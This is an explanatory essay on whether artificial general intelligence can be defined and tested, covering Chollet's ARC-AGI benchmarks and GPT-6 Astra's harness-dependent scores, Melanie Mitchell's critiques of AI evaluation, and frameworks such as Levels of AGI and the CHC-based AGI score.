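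Nobody can compute these scores in practice, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. Someone also has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet accepts both points and says he wants a useful guide rather than the one true definition. He advises comparing systems with similar built-in knowledge on the same tasks, setting a skill level they can all reach, and seeing which needs the least experience to reach it. He leaves out computing time and energy, but lists them as other kinds of efficiency that could be added.

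### General within the human range

Chollet agrees with LeCun that humans are "extremely specialized". We struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in our heads or to plan more than a few years ahead. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but in experiments they were worse at finding the longest route than the crude rule of always going to the farthest point next. We solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

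Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. If we tested people on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, their scores would correlate and we would find a general factor of fitness. But the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus. Still, human bodies that evolved for the savanna can climb Everest, so they are general in a limited sense. He thinks the same is true of human minds.

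From this he concludes that pursuing artificial general intelligence in an absolute sense is "conceptually unsound". He relies partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, though he grants that the problems in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. His main reason is that any measure needs a scope, and the only one we can currently assess is the range of tasks that matter to humans. We validate intelligence tests by checking whether they predict things people value, such as success at school, and we barely notice abilities unlike our own, such as an octopus's camouflage. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all minds and calls a human frame of reference "necessary".

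Goldfeder and colleagues' charge that human-centred definitions are inconsistent does not apply to "general in a limited sense", because Chollet does not use "general" to mean "without limits". He uses a separate word, "universality", for the ability to handle any task that anything in our universe could tackle, and he says it is not a reasonable goal. A limited range of tasks can still be open-ended, just as there are infinitely many even numbers even though the odd numbers are excluded. A machine that was general in Chollet's sense would have to learn jobs, games and sciences that nobody has invented yet, if people could learn them too.

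The objection is still right that the human range is a choice. Chollet himself calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". He also accepts that tools and teamwork make people somewhat more general, so the range has no exact limits. Still, he agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues on most of the facts, and they disagree mainly about whether to keep the word "general".

### From puzzles to games

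Chollet published his first test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 definition. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the second grid of another pair exactly. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to slide one shape until it touches another. To control for priors, the puzzles use no words or cultural symbols, only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. To control for experience, Chollet made every puzzle different and kept 200 of the original 1,000 secret.

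Scores on the test stayed low for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely improved scores. Scores rose sharply from 2024, when competitors began to train their models further during the test and OpenAI produced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3. The foundation, which Chollet set up with Mike Knoop, takes this as evidence that the test detected a real change in AI systems, from recalling patterns to working things out.

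ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used rules that take more steps to work out. People needed about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. It stayed hard for AI systems for a much shorter time than the first version did. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 (November 2026) at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation suspects that some of this skill came from training on similar puzzles. A company can have a model invent millions of them, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use this code, but the model's instructions hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the test. This shows that the model's training data included ARC data, which is unsurprising because hundreds of the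 puzzles are public, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that data. In 2019 Chollet had advised against any test for which developers could generate new data at will, and his own test no longer met that requirement once machines could write good puzzles.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player must find out by experiment what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, which get harder as they combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public, and the secret ones are harder and work differently. The designers also checked for novelty with a test that recalls Chollet's formula. They considered two games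 too similar if a single program could play both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs.

The score depends on how many moves the player makes:

level score = (moves in the human baseline / moves by the AI)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a run once the AI has used five times the baseline number of moves. Only moves that act on the game count, so the score measures how much experience a system needs, not how much computing it does.

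At release, no leading model scored above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, while the foundation reported that humans could solve 100% of the games. The two figures are not directly comparable, because models were scored against a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that this baseline was initially the second-best of ten first-time players. On 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the foundation changed it to the median player on each level and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could set an unfair standard, and that one poor level could lower the score for an otherwise excellent game. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

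The median covers only the people who completed the level. The "100%" means that at least two people finished each game, out of about ten who tried. In the data ARC Prize released for the public games, which are the easier ones, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In two games, only two people finished. The 100% figure for ARC-AGI-2 has a similar meaning, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* notes that no individual is known to have solved all 120 puzzles used for scoring AI systems.

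In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum critic momom2 calls the contrast between 100% and 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would guarantee it. The complaint is fair about the human figure, but the gap in March was real. Under the April rules, an AI gets at least 4% for any level it completes before the cut-off, so a model that scores 0.5% overall can't have completed more than about an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily. A typical visitor to the testing centre did far better than that.

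### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The gap closed within six months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of results for it, each using a different harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and tools. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories to fit its context window.

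| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Headlines compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with 62.7%. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level with a harness from Nvidia. Some of the apparent gap in intelligence between models and people may therefore have been a gap in memory.

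The foundation had good reasons to distrust harnesses. In its earlier tests, a harness that researchers had built while looking at three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another. The researchers had supplied some of the priors. The Provider Adapter seems different. It relies on documented features that any developer can use, according to The Next Web, and letting a model remember its own reasoning gives it no information about a particular game. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The higher score therefore seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% belongs to "an assembled system" and not to a model, but if intelligence is situational, as Chollet wrote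 in 2017, it always belongs to a mind together with its surroundings.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This was the median baseline from April, and the second-best player would have been harder to beat. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's efficiency may come from its notes, in which it condensed each game into a kind of algebra that recorded the positions of objects, the rules and the next moves.

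Astra was much less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while human testers received about $13 per game plus a small bonus for each win. Chollet's formula excludes cost by design.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI also changed its own ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6% in the draft announcement sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published version. The lower score matches the adapter's result at maximum effort, so OpenAI may have switched to its best run, which a note in the announcement allows. All six adapter runs scored above 96%, so the choice of run affects the score far less than the choice of harness.

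### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize foundation, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Yet ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The foundation says it had warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The benchmark's games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier and more open-ended. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result impressive but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

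The refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI, a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3, played on a coloured grid, are a small and unusual sample of human skills. But in the spring the foundation published its data on human players with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September the dataset no longer supported that claim, and the case against calling Astra AGI had to rest on skills that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test.

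Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his estimate of when AGI will arrive, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), which drew on a report in The Decoder. The article gives no new date. By November, models from Google and Anthropic had also scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6.2 had reached 100%.

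### A moving goal or a series of measurements?

Chollet's definition has hardly changed since 2019, when it already concerned how efficiently a system learns new tasks within the human range. His group has produced three tests in seven years, though, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the gap between current AI and human-level AGI as "definitionally a moving target", which might suggest that the group changes the goal whenever a machine gets close. But schools write new exams every year because pupils could memorise the old answers, and ARC-AGI-2 needed replacing for much the same reason.

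The claims about what a pass would show have changed more. In 2019 Chollet wrote that his first test could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allow fair comparisons between machines and people. Machines now get nearly everything right on it, but the foundation credits them with only some fluid intelligence, helped by a great deal of training. So a high score shows less than he had hoped. Low scores have remained more reliable as evidence, because if ordinary people can quickly learn something that a machine can't, the machine falls short of Chollet's definition, however well it does elsewhere.

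This makes the series good at refuting claims that AGI has arrived and poor at confirming them. Confirming one would require a rule, set in advance, for when to stop designing new tests, because otherwise a sceptic can always wait for the next one. For example, the foundation could announce that it will accept a system as AGI if the test designers spend two years looking for tasks that people learn faster than the system does and find none.

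The foundation's plans raise a further difficulty, because it is considering how to test for open-ended innovation and for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself better at making itself better. A game got into ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of about ten members of the public could finish it at first sight. Most of those people would fail a test of innovation, but it could still fit the definition because some people do make great innovations. No human has ever redesigned their own brain, however, so requiring AGI to do the equivalent would move the goal.

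## Why does Melanie Mitchell doubt that AGI means anything coherent?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied analogy and abstraction in people and machines since the 1980s. She agrees with Chollet that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Unlike him, she offers no definition of general intelligence, because she thinks the science needed for one does not exist yet. She argues that AI researchers misunderstand intelligence and that their tests often don't measure the abilities they are named after.

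In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) tried to explain why the field keeps swinging between high hopes and disappointment. She blamed four fallacies: that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, that what is easy for people is easy for machines, that words for human thinking correctly describe what machines do, and that intelligence is all in the brain. She wrote the paper more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so later models are a good test of her argument.

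### Climbing a tree to reach the Moon

Journalists described Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, and IBM called its Watson system a first step into a new era of computing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, the assumption that every improvement, however trivial, is progress along a single line that ends in AI. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was "making progress towards landing on the moon".

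The comparison suits a pure chess machine like Deep Blue. But Mitchell also applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and there it has held up poorly. Developers enlarged such models and trained them further, and the resulting systems write software and do original mathematics. Digital Journal's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. GPT-3 was more like an early rocket than a monkey. It was also never as narrow as Deep Blue, so its successors' progress does not refute what Mitchell said about narrow systems.

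In about 2021 Mitchell told the mathematician Steven Strogatz that game-playing programs could not transfer "their brilliance to any other domain". An Atari program had to learn its game again if someone moved the paddle a few pixels. Strogatz reminded her of this in a July 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She replied that language models are trained on everything, so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything". If the training text covers law, cookery and chemistry, competence in all three does not show that a model transferred anything from one to another.

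This is a weaker answer to the case Strogatz raised, in which a model solved an old problem of Paul Erdős's by combining two areas of mathematics in a way people had not really tried. Mitchell agreed that this was creative, but compared it to a program Douglas Lenat wrote around the 1970s, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones. The comparison fails for a finished proof, because a model that produces a correct one has done much of the sorting itself. Mitchell is right, though, that we seldom know how many wrong paths the model took first.

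### Hard for whom?

DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". Mitchell asked for whom it was challenging, and used Gary Marcus's example of charades, which is easy for people but requires acting, language and a sense of what the other players are thinking. In 2021 no machine came close to playing it. We underrate such skills because we use them unconsciously, which is also the usual explanation of Moravec's paradox.

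Mitchell's own list of the hardest things for machines included making sense of a scene, walking down a crowded pavement and carrying on a conversation. Within two years, Mitchell (2024) had instead grouped conversation with chess and translation, in an article in *Science*, as tasks that scholars had wrongly expected to require general intelligence. She may be right about all three, but the fact that machines can now do them isn't enough to show it. If it were, no task that a machine mastered could count as evidence of general intelligence.

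The warning has held up well. The companies whose models disproved the exponential time hypothesis also make the models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Anyone who assumed that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines would have expected models to succeed at the office work first.

### Can a mind do without a body?

Mitchell questions the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. As an example of that belief, she cites an estimate that a computer performing 10^15 operations per second could probably match the human brain, given the right software. She points out that this assumes no body is needed. She contrasts it with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thought depends on perception, action and emotion. Neuroscientists have found rich links between the brain structures used for thinking and those used for sensing and moving.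 Linguists point out that we describe abstract things in bodily terms, as when we "grasp" an idea. Mitchell concludes that emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense are closely interconnected in human intelligence, and that it is not clear they could be separated.

This evidence is about how humans think, and other minds might work differently. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where Mitchell presented the fallacies, warns against dismissing features of human minds as quirks, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. That caution was reasonable in 2021, but models without bodies have since produced new mathematics, so at least some abstract thought does not require a body of one's own.

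In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Mitchell accepts that language captures an enormous amount of information about the physical and social worlds. But people with bodies gathered that information, so intelligence may still require a body, even if it is someone else's. Similarly, a historian who has never left the library can describe a battle well only because soldiers wrote letters home about it.

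Some tasks need more than language. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* observes that people can play the board game Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way. Whether this matters for AGI depends on the definition. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell points out that researchers restricted AGI to "cognitive" tasks only after physical ones had proved difficult. This is a good reason to doubt claims that the original goal is near, but it doesn't make the narrower goal less coherent.

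Opponents of the embodiment argument often cite Stephen Hawking, who remained a great physicist after losing almost all movement. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes one such reply, by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that today's AI is already generally intelligent. But Hawking had the full use of his body until he was about twenty, so his case shows that a mind can stay intelligent without moving and tells us little about how a mind could become intelligent that way. Chen and colleagues also imagine an alien with no body. We might well call such a creature intelligent if we met it, but imagining it doesn't show that it could exist.

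Mitchell no longer insists that intelligence requires a body. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she called herself "agnostic" on the question and said only that having a body makes learning more efficient. Children learn language far more efficiently than language models, which train on something like 5,000 times as many words as a child meets by the age of ten, she told Nordell (2025) in *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI*. Children also run their own experiments, such as dropping cereal from a high chair to see what it does and how people react. If bodies explain much of the difference in efficiency, they matter a great deal for definitions of AGI based on learning, such as Chollet's, and much less for those based on work, such as OpenAI's.

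### A quantity or a mixture?

In the *Science* essay, Mitchell contrasts two traditions of thinking about intelligence. AI researchers often describe it as success in maximising a reward or reaching a goal, as Legg and Hutter do, and they train their systems accordingly. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and GPT-4 for predicting the next word. If intelligence is a quantity like this, a machine could have any amount of it, and some researchers expect AGI to improve itself until it is thousands or millions of times more intelligent than humans.

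Mitchell says most cognitive scientists would instead call intelligence a complex mixture of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to one evolutionary niche, which nobody can simply increase or decrease. People's goals, like many of their abilities, develop from innate needs and the society around them rather than being fixed in advance. For example, she told Nordell that she can't fix a broken leg but knows how to find a doctor.

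The two traditions conflict less than this suggests, because one mainly describes how to train or score a system and the other describes what is inside it. Natural selection favours one quantity, the number of surviving offspring, and it produced the mixture of abilities that cognitive scientists study. Training networks to predict the next word also produced a mixture of abilities. Mitchell's contrast does count against talk of a machine a million times as intelligent as a person, because nobody has a scale for measuring intelligence that way.

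Gopnik describes a trade-off between flexible learning and planning in young children, which is another reason to doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can be increased. But the trade-off applies to one brain at one age. A family has both abilities because it includes children and adults, and a developer could likewise combine a model that explores with one that plans.

The argument from culture also gives some reason to expect machines to be general. Mitchell told Riley that she agrees with LeCun that people are often not very general, and that our generality comes more from our "social embedding" than from our individual intelligence. Chollet said something similar in 2017 when he called intelligence situational. If they are right, comparing a model with a lone human leaves out most of what makes humans capable. But language models have absorbed more of written human culture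 than any person could, so on this view we should expect them to be broad. They have absorbed much less of what people learn by working beside others for years.

### Minds or libraries?

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", and Mitchell finds them throughout the field. One IBM executive, for example, claimed that Watson could "read" all the health-care texts in the world in seconds. Mitchell also includes "learning". She wrote in 2021 that a machine that had learned something in the human sense would be able to use it in different contexts, and that machines often couldn't. By that criterion, the word fits today's models better than those of 2021.

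Some researchers would drop the comparison with minds. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are cultural and social technologies. The Yale Review essay presents this view with some sympathy. It groups language models with writing, the printing press, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all give people access to what others have learned and help them coordinate. In a 2025 book review, Mitchell remarks that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any human alive. If a language model is the same kind of thing, asking whether it has general intelligence may be a mistake. Of the ideas in her writing, this one leads most directly to the conclusion that AGI is incoherent.

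The comparison we choose has practical effects. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has defended training AI on copyrighted books by saying that he too reads textbooks and creates new knowledge from them. Mitchell observes that nobody could make this argument for a library. But the library metaphor can mislead, just as the mind metaphor can. A library can't answer a question that none of its books answers, and no book contained a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Markets and bureaucracies are closer comparisons, because both produce results that none of their members could produce alone. We also judge a bureaucracy by how many kinds of problem it can handle. So even if language models are technologies without minds, it makes sense to ask how general they are.

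### What Mitchell has changed her mind about

Mitchell admits that she did not foresee how far training on human language and images would take AI. "I never would've dreamed it," she told Quanta Magazine. In 2021 she had described researchers as divided over whether more data would bring understanding or something fundamental was missing. She still leans towards the view that something is missing. She told Riley that language models do not yet have the analogy and "world models" (internal models of how things work) that people use to deal with novelty. In the June 2026 essay she adds that people seek out information and care about the consequences of what they do, while a language model passively predicts words. She is undecided about whether intelligence needs a body, but firm that training on language alone will not make AI humanlike.

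Part of that essay is already out of date. She wrote that AI systems struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data, but three months later GPT-6 Astra roughly matched people on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

### What a score means in a machine

Mitchell's criticism of tests has changed little since 2021, and it still applies to newer results. By 2021, the best systems had already beaten human scores on benchmarks with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", and headline writers had announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Psychologists would first ask whether such a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is said to measure.

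A test that has construct validity for people may not have it for machines. Someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent years studying law, and has probably learned to notice when a client is leaving something out. The exam doesn't test this skill, but a person's passing is some evidence of it. A machine may have reached the same score in a different way. According to The Yale Review essay, human tests rest on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large portions of the internet. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

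Machines can also be right for the wrong reason. In 2018 researchers described a network that was very accurate at identifying malignant skin lesions, partly because photographs of malignant ones more often included a ruler. Mitchell's favourite precedent is Clever Hans, a German horse who seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's expressions to tell when to stop. He failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face, or if the questioner didn't know the answer.

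Her remedy is to test machines as psychologists test animals and babies, who can't explain themselves either. She described it in a lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, written up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. One method is to change a detail of the task that shouldn't matter. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on analogy puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" When Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave similar puzzles with a reordered alphabet, people did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse.

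Another method is to ask how the machine got its answer. Mitchell's group gave simplified ARC puzzles to OpenAI's o3 and to models from Anthropic and Google, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When people drew the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 gave a rule that didn't fit the examples but happened to produce the right grid. Scores can also be too low, because models that saw pictures instead of numbers standing for colours sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid, for instance by misjudging its size.

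The rule a model states is only a rough guide to what it is doing, though Mitchell found that the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they drew, whether the grids were right or wrong. The models she tested are also old now. A wrong rule is less likely to go undetected in ARC-AGI-3 than in the puzzles, because a player who has guessed one will usually fail a later level. But we still can't learn from ARC-AGI-3 whether a model that plays efficiently has the other abilities we would expect in a person who played equally well.

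Finding that out takes time. In 2007 psychologists reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group suggested that the babies just liked the way the climbing puppet bounced at the top. In 2024 a study across 37 laboratories found no preference. Mitchell admires this persistence and wants more of it in AI research. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so they would go through dozens during a seventeen-year argument. Tests of machines need to be much quicker to check, or to concern features that successive models share.

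Doubts about construct validity count against claims to have measured general intelligence, but they don't show that the idea is incoherent. An exam score can overstate a machine's legal ability only if there is such a thing as legal ability. Mitchell herself does not call AGI meaningless. In 2024 she wrote that its coherence was "still under debate", and that long-term scientific work would have to settle the matter.

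## Can AGI be defined precisely enough to test for?

Mitchell would ask whether a test measures general intelligence, but we can't answer that until someone has said what the test is supposed to measure. Since 2023 several groups have tried to replace one-sentence definitions of AGI with lists of abilities and pass marks. They disagree over which abilities to count, which people to compare machines with, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

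### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a grid similar to the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Its two axes are performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level of performance.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel set out performance thresholds in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system does at least as well as the median skilled adult across most tasks. "Expert" requires reaching the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming everyone. AlphaGo was a narrow Virtuoso system, while the language models of about 2024 were only "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent. Aguilera Briones notes that Competent AGI is the level closest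 to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

Placing a system on the grid requires a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues had in mind a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, but left the list to later work. The word "most" also creates a sharp cutoff. With a list of 100 tasks, a system that reached the median on 51 and failed the rest would be Competent AGI, while one that reached the 99th percentile on 49 and failed the rest would not be general at all.

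*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticise the grid for treating generality as all or nothing and propose five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) instead adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. More grades make the division between narrow and general less sharp, but someone still has to decide when two tasks differ enough to count separately.

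The comparison with skilled adults is more demanding than "Competent" suggests. If skilled adults are the people who regularly do a task, a Competent system must match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting, the median programmer at programming, and so on for most tasks, which no single person comes close to doing.

### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the detail that the grid lacks. It uses a list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human cognition to spell out what a well-educated adult can do.

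The model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as associative memory (linking a name to a face, for example) and spatial scanning (finding a path through a maze). Narrow abilities that correlate closely across people form broad abilities in the middle layer, such as reasoning, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and the general factor, g, at the top summarises what they share. The model draws on more than a century of factor analysis, and almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it, openly or implicitly.

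Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten abilities from the model and give each a tenth of the total "AGI score". They published scores for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
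| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has smaller parts that are scored separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the single point for adaptation. Adaptation is tested with a card-sorting game in which the player must infer a hidden rule from being told which moves are right. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling today's shopping list or the plot of a film from last weekend.

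These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, although several generations of stronger models had come out.

Grading is the first step that requires judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples but do not fix a set of questions, and people mark the answers by hand using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train on the questions, and the definition need not change when a benchmark stops being useful. The drawback, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept, is that two honest graders can reach different totals.

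The pass mark is also higher than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. Many well-educated adults would get at least one of the paper's sample questions wrong. These cover the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture.

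A model of human differences may not be the right source for the list. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model groups abilities by how they vary from person to person, and they may vary differently between machines. Anyone who can follow a long document can normally remember a conversation from the day before, but GPT-5 got full marks for reading and none for storing memories. This is a good reason to test machines' abilities separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. It also means that evidence from people can't show that these ten headings are the natural way to divide those abilities.

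Hendrycks and colleagues want to test for the underlying abilities because a system's strengths can mask its weaknesses, a problem they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories may keep a whole project in its context window, the text it can take in at once. One that recalls facts inaccurately may search the web. They argue that the first workaround is inefficient and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, tests of long tasks will expose the weakness. But if a system with well-organized notes can manage such tasks as well as people do, it is hard to see why an employer should care that it lacks human-like memory. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra played very efficiently with the help of its own notes.

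### A profile instead of a score

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper whose co-authors include Morris and Shane Legg, takes the opposite view of workarounds. Its framework evaluates what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and treats built-in tools as part of the system.

The framework's ten faculties differ from the ten in *A Definition of AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed a tenth of the score, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

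In their method, evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an independent check. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including access to the same tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. This gives a profile of ten percentiles, which don't have to be averaged into a single score.

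The framework has no results so far. Burnell and colleagues plot profiles only for three hypothetical systems, and say that good tests are lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. In March, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced Google's public competition to create tests.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that including tools causes a problem. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. They recommend giving the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

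A test that doesn't average scores across faculties still needs a passing mark. One reasonable mark for AGI would be to beat the median person on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues describe such a system as matching at least half of the human sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but most people are below average at something. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Under the same assumption, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would beat only about one person in eleven on all of them.

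### How the averaging rule picks the winner

Anyone who wants a single number from a profile has to decide how to combine its scores. Suppose system A scores 90, 90 and 20 on three abilities, and system B scores 65 on each.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 66.7 | 65 |
| Third ability counts double | 55 | 65 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the three scores multiplied together) | 54.5 | 65 |
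| Lowest score | 20 | 65 |

A wins under equal weights, but its lead disappears once the third ability counts about 11% more than each of the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, and they call this one of many possible schemes. But even with equal weights, the total score depends on how finely we divide the abilities. They count storing and retrieving long-term memories as two abilities. If we merged these and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 61%.

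Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to any rule that lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. His measure uses a family of averages:

AGI(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

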